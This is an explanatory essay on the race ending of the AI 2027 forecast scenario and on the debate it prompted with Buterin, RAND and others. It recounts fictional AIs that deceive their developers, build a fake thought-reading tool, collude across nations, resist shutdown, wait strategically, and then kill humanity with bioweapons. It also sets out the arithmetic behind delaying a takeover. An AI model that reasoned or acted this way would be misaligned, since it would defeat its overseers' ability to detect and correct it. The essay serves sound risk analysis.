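# The world after a misaligned AI takeover, as scenario endings portray it

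## What is a race-style ending, and who wrote the best-known one?

AI forecasters sometimes write scenarios, which are dated stories of how AI development might go. Several end with AIs in control of the world and pursuing goals that nobody meant them to have. In a race-style ending, this happens because a developer sees signs that its AI is untrustworthy but keeps using it to avoid falling behind a rival, and never gets control back. The best-known example is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In that ending, the AIs kill humanity in mid-2030 and then build a world that suits their own preferences.

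### The authors and their method

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a rougher scenario in 2021, parts of which came true. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen had worked in AI safety research and policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material in livelier prose.

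The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next until the scenario reached an end. The writers then discarded the draft and started over, many times. According to the web edition, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and this process led them to the race ending, in which humanity dies.

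The scenario's writers wanted the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so they reversed a decision late in the story. In this slowdown ending, as the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes it, the developer discovers that its AI is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans stay in control. The writers found this ending harder to write because they had to steer toward a good result from a bad position. The first ending came from guessing what would happen next, while the second is the most likely route they could find to an outcome they had chosen beforehand.

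Neither ending is a recommendation. AI 2027 states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and in the notes Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope none of it comes to pass. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the choices people make in both branches.

### Misalignment and takeover

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real AI company is ahead. OpenBrain writes a document called the Spec, which requires its AIs to help the user, obey the law and be honest. It trains each AI to follow the Spec but cannot look inside the AI to check whether the training worked. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

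In the story, nobody intends this. It results from what the training rewards. Agent-4, the company's AI in September 2027, trains mostly on hard tasks with a score at the end. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot tell honest claims from ones that merely look honest. Training therefore strengthens whatever tendencies score best. AI 2027 calls these tendencies drives, because the AI ends up pursuing things like working code, knowledge, power and the approval of evaluators for their own sake. It compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and complies with regulations only as far as he must.

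AI 2027 distinguishes an AI that is merely misaligned from one that works against its makers. Agent-3, the predecessor, flatters people and hides its failures, but it has no plans of its own. Agent-4 is a collective of hundreds of thousands of copies that understands its goals differ from OpenBrain's and deceives the company to achieve them. Individual copies do not mind being shut down, since this happens every day in ordinary research, but the collective does. It also has almost no concern for human preferences, much as most people have none for those of insects. Much depends on that last assumption, which is uncertain. A note in the scenario calls it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about human well-being and rights at least to some extent.

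An AI takeover has happened once misaligned AIs hold effectively all power over the world. It can happen without violence and without people noticing. In the race ending, humans lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, while the economy is booming and people are cheerful, and they live for another two and a half years.

The Hugging Face hack of 2026, a real incident, gives some idea of a takeover's early steps. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued in public lectures that the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. According to the published summary of the lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the agents mainly lacked a view of humans as obstacles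 and the ambition to take over completely. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

### The story up to the end of 2029

The two endings diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that copies are thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. The evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials in response. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, and OpenBrain retrains it until the warning signs disappear.

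Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. The humans expect Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 wants it to serve Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 therefore has its own alignment problem, as well as a philosophical one, because its drives conflict and it does not know which it would endorse on reflection. It postpones most of this by giving Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, so that the collective can work out later what it wants.

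Agent-5 gains power mostly by getting permission. It gives excellent advice, lobbies well and supplies the committee with the evidence it wants, including a tool for reading AI thoughts that works in every test but falsely reports Agent-5's thoughts as benign. The AI Futures Project deliberately kept this part mundane, so the plot requires only a very good lobbyist, not an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup at the end of 2027, but it waits because humans might still be able to switch it off, and a few years' delay is minor compared with losing everything.

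In China, DeepCent-2 guesses what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same given the chance. Its goals are also misaligned, though somewhat different, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by opening special economic zones where AI does the planning and the usual rules do not apply. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their new capacity to build more. This robot economy is necessary to the plot because the AIs cannot do without humans while they still rely on them to run mines and power plants.

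The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty that the AIs propose. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its supposed goal is for both nations and everyone else to flourish, but it actually carries out a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. For the rest of that year people live on a lavish basic income, most diseases have cures, and nothing bad happens.

| Date in the story | Event |
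|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes Agent-5, and OpenBrain deploys it internally |
| December 2027 | Humans have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| 2028 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make their bargain; Agent-5 reaches the public; both countries build robot factories |
| 2029 | The United States and China replace their AIs with Consensus-1 |
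| Early 2030 | The robot economy outgrows its zones and spreads into human areas |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity |
| 2035 | Rings of satellites orbit the sun, and research facilities cover the Earth |

### Whose world it is

Consensus-1 carries out the killing and the building, but AI 2027 calls the Earth of 2035 "Agent-4's version of utopia", even though Agent-4 has by then been obsolete for years. This is because Agent-5 never had tastes of its own. Its purpose was to secure the world for Agent-4, and Consensus-1 inherited that purpose when it took over the interests of its two parent AIs. The contents of the world after 2030 therefore reflect what OpenBrain's training rewarded in 2027: doing research, impressing evaluation systems, and enlarging the collective.

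In a note, *AI 2027* borrows the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means a generation with the power to shape all later ones as it pleases. In the race ending, the conditioners are the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterpart. In the slowdown ending, they are the ten or so people on the Oversight Committee, which is also somewhat worrying.

The chain of command leaves two points unresolved. First, if the bargain with the Chinese AI was a real compromise, the world of 2035 should partly reflect that AI's preferences. AI 2027 acknowledges that it would, but leaves this out because it "didn’t seem important". Second, Agent-4 had Agent-5 built because it had not yet decided which of its own drives were its real goals. The story assumes that once Agent-4 had time to think, it kept roughly the drives that training gave it. That is possible, but nothing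 in the plot requires it.

### What kind of forecast it is

The authors are more confident in the early part of the scenario than the late part. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, when AIs do more and more of the AI research, they give their median guess and say progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. From the branching point on, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they liken to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They still described this part in detail because they thought the exercise would lose much of its value if they said only that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

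The AI 2027 team describes the race ending as "what seemed most plausible" to them, which is best read as naming their leading candidate among a great many detailed futures. It does not commit them to thinking that bioweapons in mid-2030 are more likely than not. Lifland explained the trade-off in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses to work with, even when any particular one is unlikely. The team aimed for as much plausibility as that level of detail allows, which may not be very much. If a plot needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of coming true, though it may still be likelier than any other plot of the same length.

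The same goes for the dates. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. Their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The dates in the table are part of the story. The authors' actual forecasts are about when AI will reach capability milestones. They now revise these forecasts every few months, and the predicted dates have moved later and then earlier again.

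In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had predicted. News articles reported this, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that the coverage contained substantial errors. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%.

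By then the forecast dates were already moving earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a company would choose over its entire human software staff from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly in an August update.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless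 somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones. *AI 2027* places it in August 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

Commentators differ on how far to trust this. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the move toward shorter timelines but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the trend lines altogether in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that, in OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task that its AIs complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October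 than the scenario predicted.

At the end of November, Kokotajlo discussed the question with the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. But besides timelines, they also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat us, and whether it matters much that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

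## How and when are humans killed, and could it happen that way?

In the race ending, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone within hours in mid-2030, using biological weapons it has already spread through the population. The AI Futures Project covers this in one short paragraph, and critics have asked whether any AI could wipe out humanity so neatly. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects real events would be messier but still thinks humanity's position would be grim.

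### The events of 2030

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. It is also growing too fast to avoid polluting. People would have resisted this expansion earlier in the story, but trillions of dollars are now at stake and the AIs have captured governments and the media, so Consensus-1 has little trouble getting permission to build in human areas.

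For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". The passage gives no other motive. Consensus-1 has little to fear from people at this point, since everyone in the story knows that humans would lose a fight, and nothing suggests that it hates them. The explanation is thin, because the government was already granting building permits freely and the story doesn't specify what people were still holding up. This weakness concerns whether an AI in this position would need to kill anyone, which is a separate question from whether it could.

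Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which spread quietly until they have infected almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that arguably only a few people have really died, and they stress the word "arguably".

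In this version, nobody has a reason to react until nearly everyone is infected, whereas an ordinary epidemic would give people time to hear about deaths elsewhere and isolate themselves. Drones kill anyone the weapons miss. There is no war or resistance, which critics find the hardest part to believe.

### Why the AIs wait so long

Agent-5 passes up a possible coup in December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it would lose only a "tiny sliver" of the lightcone by starting to colonize space a few years later. The lightcone here means everything that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, given that nothing travels faster than light. If Agent-5 had attempted a coup in 2027, humans still had more physical power than the AIs, including nuclear weapons, and might have stopped it permanently or set it back a long way.

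An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and doesn't care when it gets them, can gain by delaying a takeover even if the delay only slightly raises its chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover succeeds today, *q* the chance that it succeeds after a delay, and *d* the share of the reachable universe that the AI loses by delaying. Its expected share is *p* if it strikes now and *q*(1 − *d*) if it waits, so it should wait whenever *q*(1 − *d*) is greater than *p*. Even if it lost a thousandth of the reachable universe by waiting, raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.1% would justify the delay. A delay of a few years would lose far less than a thousandth, so much smaller improvements would also justify it.

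This only works if *q* rises with time. An AI has good reason to hurry if it expects its developer to replace it next month, expects a rival to strike first, or prefers rewards sooner rather than later. The plot removes these pressures one at a time. Agent-4 designs its own replacement, so being replaced doesn't hurt it. DeepCent-2, the only serious rival, agrees to a bargain. The humans who suspect something have lost the argument inside the company and have no other way to act. Real AIs might still face these pressures, and those that did might attempt a takeover earlier and with worse odds.

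The note about the lightcone concerns Agent-5 in 2027. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for the later wait in the main text. Consensus-1 cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and can improve its odds by gathering more power, so it holds off for an unusually long time by human standards. By late 2029, robots can do most of the work people once did, and the generals have already put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Consensus-1 therefore probably has much less to gain from waiting, though it still loses almost nothing by doing so.

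This changes when the factories run out of room and leaving people alone starts to slow construction. Consensus-1 attacks once that delay outweighs whatever small risk remains. The date of the killing therefore depends heavily on how fast the robot economy grows. In the story, it spreads across large parts of the ocean within about two years of the first zones. If that growth took 20 years instead, by the same reasoning people would have many more years of apparent safety.

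### Why it looks like success

Those years seem like the best in human history to the people living through them. Poverty has ended, the world is more stable than ever, and the Dow Jones has passed one million. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to, but people trust them more with each week that they don't, and to most people it seems that somebody has solved alignment.

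An aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would behave the same way until the misaligned one attacked, so a quiet week is not evidence for either. People in the story reason as though a misaligned AI would be impatient. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the AI in charge is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would have a 2% chance of striking in any given week. After 100 quiet weeks, this person should be about 88% confident that the AI is aligned. But if a misaligned AI would be certain to wait at least that long, their confidence should still be 50%.

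The public has also heard warnings of AI-made bioweapons, floods of disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which happened. By 2028 AI safety researchers have become a joke. Some admit they were wrong, and others mellow after long talks with Agent-5, which is wise and easy to love. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical argument from that time. A doubter points out that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, which are documents meant to show that an AI is safe to use. The other person answers that the safety cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened. The doubter thinks some of the assumptions are subtly flawed, but the other person is tired of hearing about it.

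One of these safety cases is correct. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, it receives a demonstration that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests, and a note confirms that this is true. People have good evidence that nobody can misuse Agent-5 to hurt them but no good evidence about what it would do for reasons of its own, and someone could easily confuse the two.

This part of the story seems more robust than the killing. It requires only an AI that can tell when an attack would fail and is willing to wait, not bioweapons or any other particular technology. It also makes the ending hard to test, because a world heading for it would look much like one where everything had gone well. People would need some other way to tell the two apart, such as a reliable method for inspecting an AI's goals.

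### Buterin's objection

Most critics of *AI 2027* dispute its dates, but Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes its final step, in which the AI kills people with a disease. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI to arrive later than it does in the scenario, but he accepts the scenario's pace and its misaligned AI for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. The scenario's own chart of technologies shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading, and a society with medicine that good should be very hard to kill with a disease.

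He lists several defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation and filtering can clean indoor air, constant testing can let people know within hours that they are infected, and monitoring can detect viruses that nobody has seen before. There may also be safer and more general ways to strengthen the immune system. He estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, fast testing by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. These are rough guesses about existing diseases. Monitoring matters even if they are wrong, because the plot depends on an infection reaching almost the whole world undetected.

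Buterin concedes that installing all this in time would be unrealistic in the world of 2025. But he argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in people's buildings by then. He also finds it implausible that people would not have a wearable device by that point to protect them from any infection or poison.

He claims that a "clean annihilation" is unlikely, not that humans would win. He thinks even this helps, because an AI that already holds a strong position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. A war fought with AI-designed diseases would still be extremely dangerous, and his argument about disease doesn't cover some other weapons, such as the mosquito-sized killer drones that exist in the story by 2029.

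The deterrence argument fits Consensus-1 well, since that AI puts a very high priority on reliability. But an AI that loses almost nothing by waiting could instead put off the attack until the defences no longer work. Deterrence would have to hold for as long as the AI stayed in power, while the AI kept getting stronger. Buterin's defences might therefore delay an attack by anywhere from a few months to decades.

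His argument also has three preconditions, which he states openly:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run the world's physical security, and they can't all be puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences and disable them all at once.
- It must not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the question of local control could go either way, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. He is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. If software developers can also use superintelligent bug-finders, they can find flaws before releasing the code, which favours defenders in the long run. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence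 is probably much weaker than the story supposes. To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have their own AIs that check what the more powerful AI tells them. It might be enough for politicians, civil servants and a few others in key positions to have them.

### The replies

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and answered it point by point. His main reply concerns the second-strongest AI. In the race ending, nobody works out how to make a powerful AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it to check their own AI's advice anyway. Smaller companies might eventually build a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability, but too late to matter. Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during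 2028, although this isn't in the published race ending.

The people in the story get wonderful technology, but they get it from the AIs that will later kill them. If a wearable device would interfere with the plan, the AIs can choose not to invent it or make sure it doesn't work. This seems to me the strongest reply to Buterin's point about symmetry, because only the AIs control the technology.

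Kokotajlo grants that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, if it had time to prepare. But he doubts that one would exist close enough to the front of the race, because he expects a company that took the time to make its AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind its rivals. Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on risks from advanced AI, replied that even a six-month lag would be fine, because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. They disagree about how fast events would move, since a six-month lead matters much less if factories take years to build than if the robot economy doubles within a year.

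In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any humans can think of, so finding flaws in the bioweapon plan shows little. He also doubted that having more AI companies would help, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and the AIs might share the same faults.

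Demski's point about better plans is plausible, but if the answer to every flaw in a plan is that the AI would have a better one, then the detailed plan is no longer evidence that the AI would win. The argument then depends on how large the gap in ability is and how much the AI controls when the fight starts. Both matter, as the scenario's chess comparison shows, because a grandmaster will beat a beginner from an even position but not from every position. By 2030 Consensus-1 has the factories and the weapons as well as the skill, so its starting position isn't much of a limit in the story. It would limit an AI that tried the same thing in 2027.

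Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, disputed the assumption that people build defences when they can. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had first built an AI to talk them out of it. Governments didn't shut down risky virus research after Covid-19 either. These examples show that defences often come late, but not how people would behave if superintelligent AIs made defences nearly free, as Buterin describes.

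### Would anyone notice the sabotage?

Kokotajlo's reply works only if the AIs can hold back the most important defences without arousing suspicion. Davidson wasn't sure they could. If an AI kept missing ideas it should have had, people might notice and train the behaviour away, perhaps removing the misalignment too.

Kokotajlo thought that the AIs could easily get away with funding a showy collection of defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop a takeover. He compared them to OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing a few people from gaining too much power, he said, they would be pioneering better forms of corporate governance and lobbying to make them compulsory. He doesn't think they are doing this, but few people treat it as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they should.

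Davidson proposed a test in which OpenBrain's staff would ask Agent-1, an early model, for the 50 most promising defences, and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the test would help. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could run the same test on OpenAI today. He said they might well find that the company was doing none of the experts' top ten ideas, and nothing would come of it.

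Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought this comparison understated the power of the staff. He argued that a company's control over its own AIs is less like the influence a few non-profits have on OpenAI, which is too weak to change what it does, and more like the influence the US government and most of civil society would have together, which would probably be enough. Kokotajlo called this fair. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI, with only a few junior employees worried about it.

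That concession moves the dispute back to 2027, to whether OpenBrain's leaders trust their AI. If they distrust it, they can compare its ideas with those of experts and act on what they find, but nobody with any authority will run that test if they trust it. In the race ending, the committee settles this by voting to keep using Agent-4, long before anyone needs a defence against disease.

Another weakness of the comparison with OpenAI is that people disagree about what good corporate governance is, but can usually tell whether a medical treatment works. By late 2029 the AIs have cured most diseases, so a conspicuous failure to protect people from epidemics would look odd. But nobody in the story realizes that Agent-5's tool for reading AI thoughts is fake, and sabotage of that kind would be much harder to spot than a missing idea.

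Lifland, commenting on the same post, thought the important question was whether humans could learn to evaluate alignment in 2028. The AIs must have some way of checking that their successors share their goals, and they would have to stop humans from discovering it. He thought superintelligent AIs could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

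One misaligned AI might also betray the others. Davidson pointed out that a single AI could expose the plot, and that humans can offer it a deal backed by laws and courts, while AIs planning a coup have little reason to believe each other's promises. Finnveden supported offering such deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Humans probably wouldn't offer a large share of all future resources, and once the AIs were capable enough, humans couldn't judge which one was telling the truth. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 could have exposed the plot but sides with Agent-5.

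### A messier war

Kokotajlo conceded a good part of Buterin's case. His gut feeling is that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the story, because history usually is. The writers were also under pressure to keep the text short and simple. He could imagine something more like a messy war than a single silent strike. But he wrote that if the government and the company both trust a deceptive superintelligence, it has both more skill and a stronger position than humans do.

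Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's defensive measures could prevent a strike that kills everyone at once, if the preconditions hold. He thinks it would be much harder to prevent Consensus-1 from winning the war that follows. France, for example, would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies, and a power grid that no AI can hack would not be enough for that.

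Finnveden thought governments might avoid this by not letting one AI control the whole military. They may want several companies to supply their armed forces, so different units might run on different AIs. He thought this was worth pushing for, although the AIs could still all be misaligned and work together. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces without relying on OpenBrain's AIs being aligned. He didn't expect it to, because this would slow the country down in its race with China, and by then its leaders would believe the AIs were safe.

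The concession is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the delay. If an AI expects a messy war and loses almost nothing by waiting, it should wait until it can win cleanly. A messy war is more likely if something forces the AI to act early, such as a researcher finding proof of its plans or another AI threatening to reveal them. So the patient Consensus-1 of the story and the messy war that Kokotajlo finds more realistic probably belong in different scenarios. In the messier one, humans have learned something that the people in *AI 2027* never do, which might improve their chances.

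Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs have won the trust of leaders but can't take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the trustworthy AIs and when. The challenge is fair because the weak points of a plan often show up only when someone has to put dates on it, and putting dates on the bioweapon plan exposes its weak points too.

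### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. It published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

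They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Extinction is a demanding standard, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not cause extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out, and the nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone.

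The team judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, the researchers couldn't determine whether this risk was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. They took the climate route most seriously as a physical possibility, because some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make it uninhabitable. However, it was unclear to them how AI would help cause this.

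The team also identified four things that an AI would need in any of these cases. The race ending provides all of them.

| What an AI would need, according to RAND | What happens in the race ending |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way |
| Control over key physical systems | AIs run the factories and much of the military |
| The ability to survive without human maintainers | Robots can run the economy by themselves |
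| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Agent-5 wins over the government, and most people think alignment is solved |

Today's AIs would fail at least on maintenance. The Sociable reports that the RAND researchers expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. The AIs in *AI 2027* avoid this problem by waiting, since by 2030 the robots no longer need people. The drones in the mid-2030 passage also deal with isolated communities, which RAND saw as the main obstacle. Vermeer's article is sceptical, but his team's findings fit the story's plot quite well. They suggest that killing everyone is very hard without control of the physical economy, which the AIs in the story gain first.

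The study has limits when applied to an AI far above human ability. It considered each route mostly by itself, although it acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. It also covered only known dangers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the researchers, who were in effect trying to guess what something much smarter than them would do, gave no reason why an advanced AI should keep to these three routes.

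RAND concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but it did not consider industrial expansion. An economy that doubles every year and covers the land, the oceans and the icecaps with factories might eventually make the Earth unlivable without anyone intending it. In *AI 2027*, this expansion is well under way and already causing pollution when the killing starts.

The Existential Risk Observatory also argues that RAND asked about the wrong stage. Conquerors rarely need to kill the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI could take control similarly, or through manipulation and bribery, and could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time. A commenter complained that the article never gives a concrete example,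 and that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools. The reply was that an AI in control wouldn't be in a hurry.

In *AI 2027*, too, humans lose control first, in 2027, and are killed in 2030. This order makes it easier to accept that extinction is feasible, because the AI doesn't need to win a war against a prepared enemy. But the example of Rotterdam doesn't show that extinction would follow, since most of the Dutch survived the occupation that ended their independence.

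### Method and outcome

Much of this criticism concerns the method of killing. Clean air, fast testing and better immunity would make a silent infection less likely to reach everyone, and RAND's arithmetic about survivors shows why any single weapon might leave some people alive. These points cast doubt on the mid-2030 paragraph, but less on the claim that humans would lose, because Consensus-1 would still control the factories and armies and could try something else.

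Buterin's preconditions matter more to the outcome. The misaligned AIs may never gain complete control if some powerful AIs are loyal to people, local authorities control their own defences and critical computers are secure. The same is true if OpenBrain's staff can catch an AI withholding good ideas. These would be objections to the scenario's account of 2027 to 2029, and most of the work to meet the conditions has to happen before then. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would leave more time for that work.

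Deterrence might lead an AI that already rules the world to leave people alive, because attacking them could be riskier than building around them. The AI could still stay in charge, which many people would call a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A strong defence against disease might greatly lower the chance of extinction but hardly change the chance that AIs end up in control.

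## What do the AIs build on Earth and in space, and would it have value?

By 2035 the AIs in the race ending have rebuilt the surface of the Earth for research and put trillions of tons of satellites into orbit around the sun. This is physically possible, and a tiny fraction of one planet would supply the material, but finishing within five years would be much harder. Whether the result would be good for anyone depends partly on whether the AIs can feel anything, which the story doesn't address.

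### The Earth and the rings in 2035

In late 2029, before it kills anyone, Consensus-1 is already preparing for space, using drones from the special economic zones to speed up the manufacturing that space travel requires. After the killing, its robots spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have launched planetary material into space and formed it into rings of satellites. On Earth they have built datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders, whose research the AI Futures Project calls "enormously successful and impressive". The AIs and the human-like creatures are the only ones left to admire it.

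All this follows from Agent-4's drives. While planning its successor in 2027, Agent-4 thinks about how much it could learn if it directed the whole world's industry and science. The misaligned Chinese AI of the slowdown ending would similarly like to work on interesting research forever and gradually colonize the stars to supply it. More research takes more computers and laboratories, which take energy and material, so Kokotajlo and Lifland give "the resources" as the reason for colonizing space.

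AI 2027 adds that if Earth is special to Agent-4, the AIs can preserve it and take material from Mercury, asteroids and other bodies instead. In the story, they rebuild Earth anyway. The remark is about what Agent-4 might feel for the planet, not for people, but it implies that the AIs don't need Earth for their project.

Companies already plan to build in space for the same reason, on a smaller scale. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wants data centers in space to make better use of the sun's energy, and Fortune reports that Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data-center satellites, according to Fortune (2026). If each weighed a tonne, together they would have a millionth of the mass of a trillion-tonne ring.

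### How much is a trillion tonnes?

One trillion tonnes, or 10^15 kg, is a low reading of "trillions". The story doesn't specify what the satellites do, but collecting sunlight is the obvious purpose. Suppose they weigh 1 kg per square metre. They then cover 10^15 square metres, and at Earth's distance from the sun each square metre receives about 1,360 watts:

10^15 m² × 1,360 W/m² ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 W

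That is almost eight times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and roughly 70,000 times the about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) that humanity uses. The total depends heavily on the satellites' assumed weight. At 4 kg per square metre, they would collect only about twice the sunlight the Earth receives, while a bare iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would collect about a thousand times what the Earth receives.

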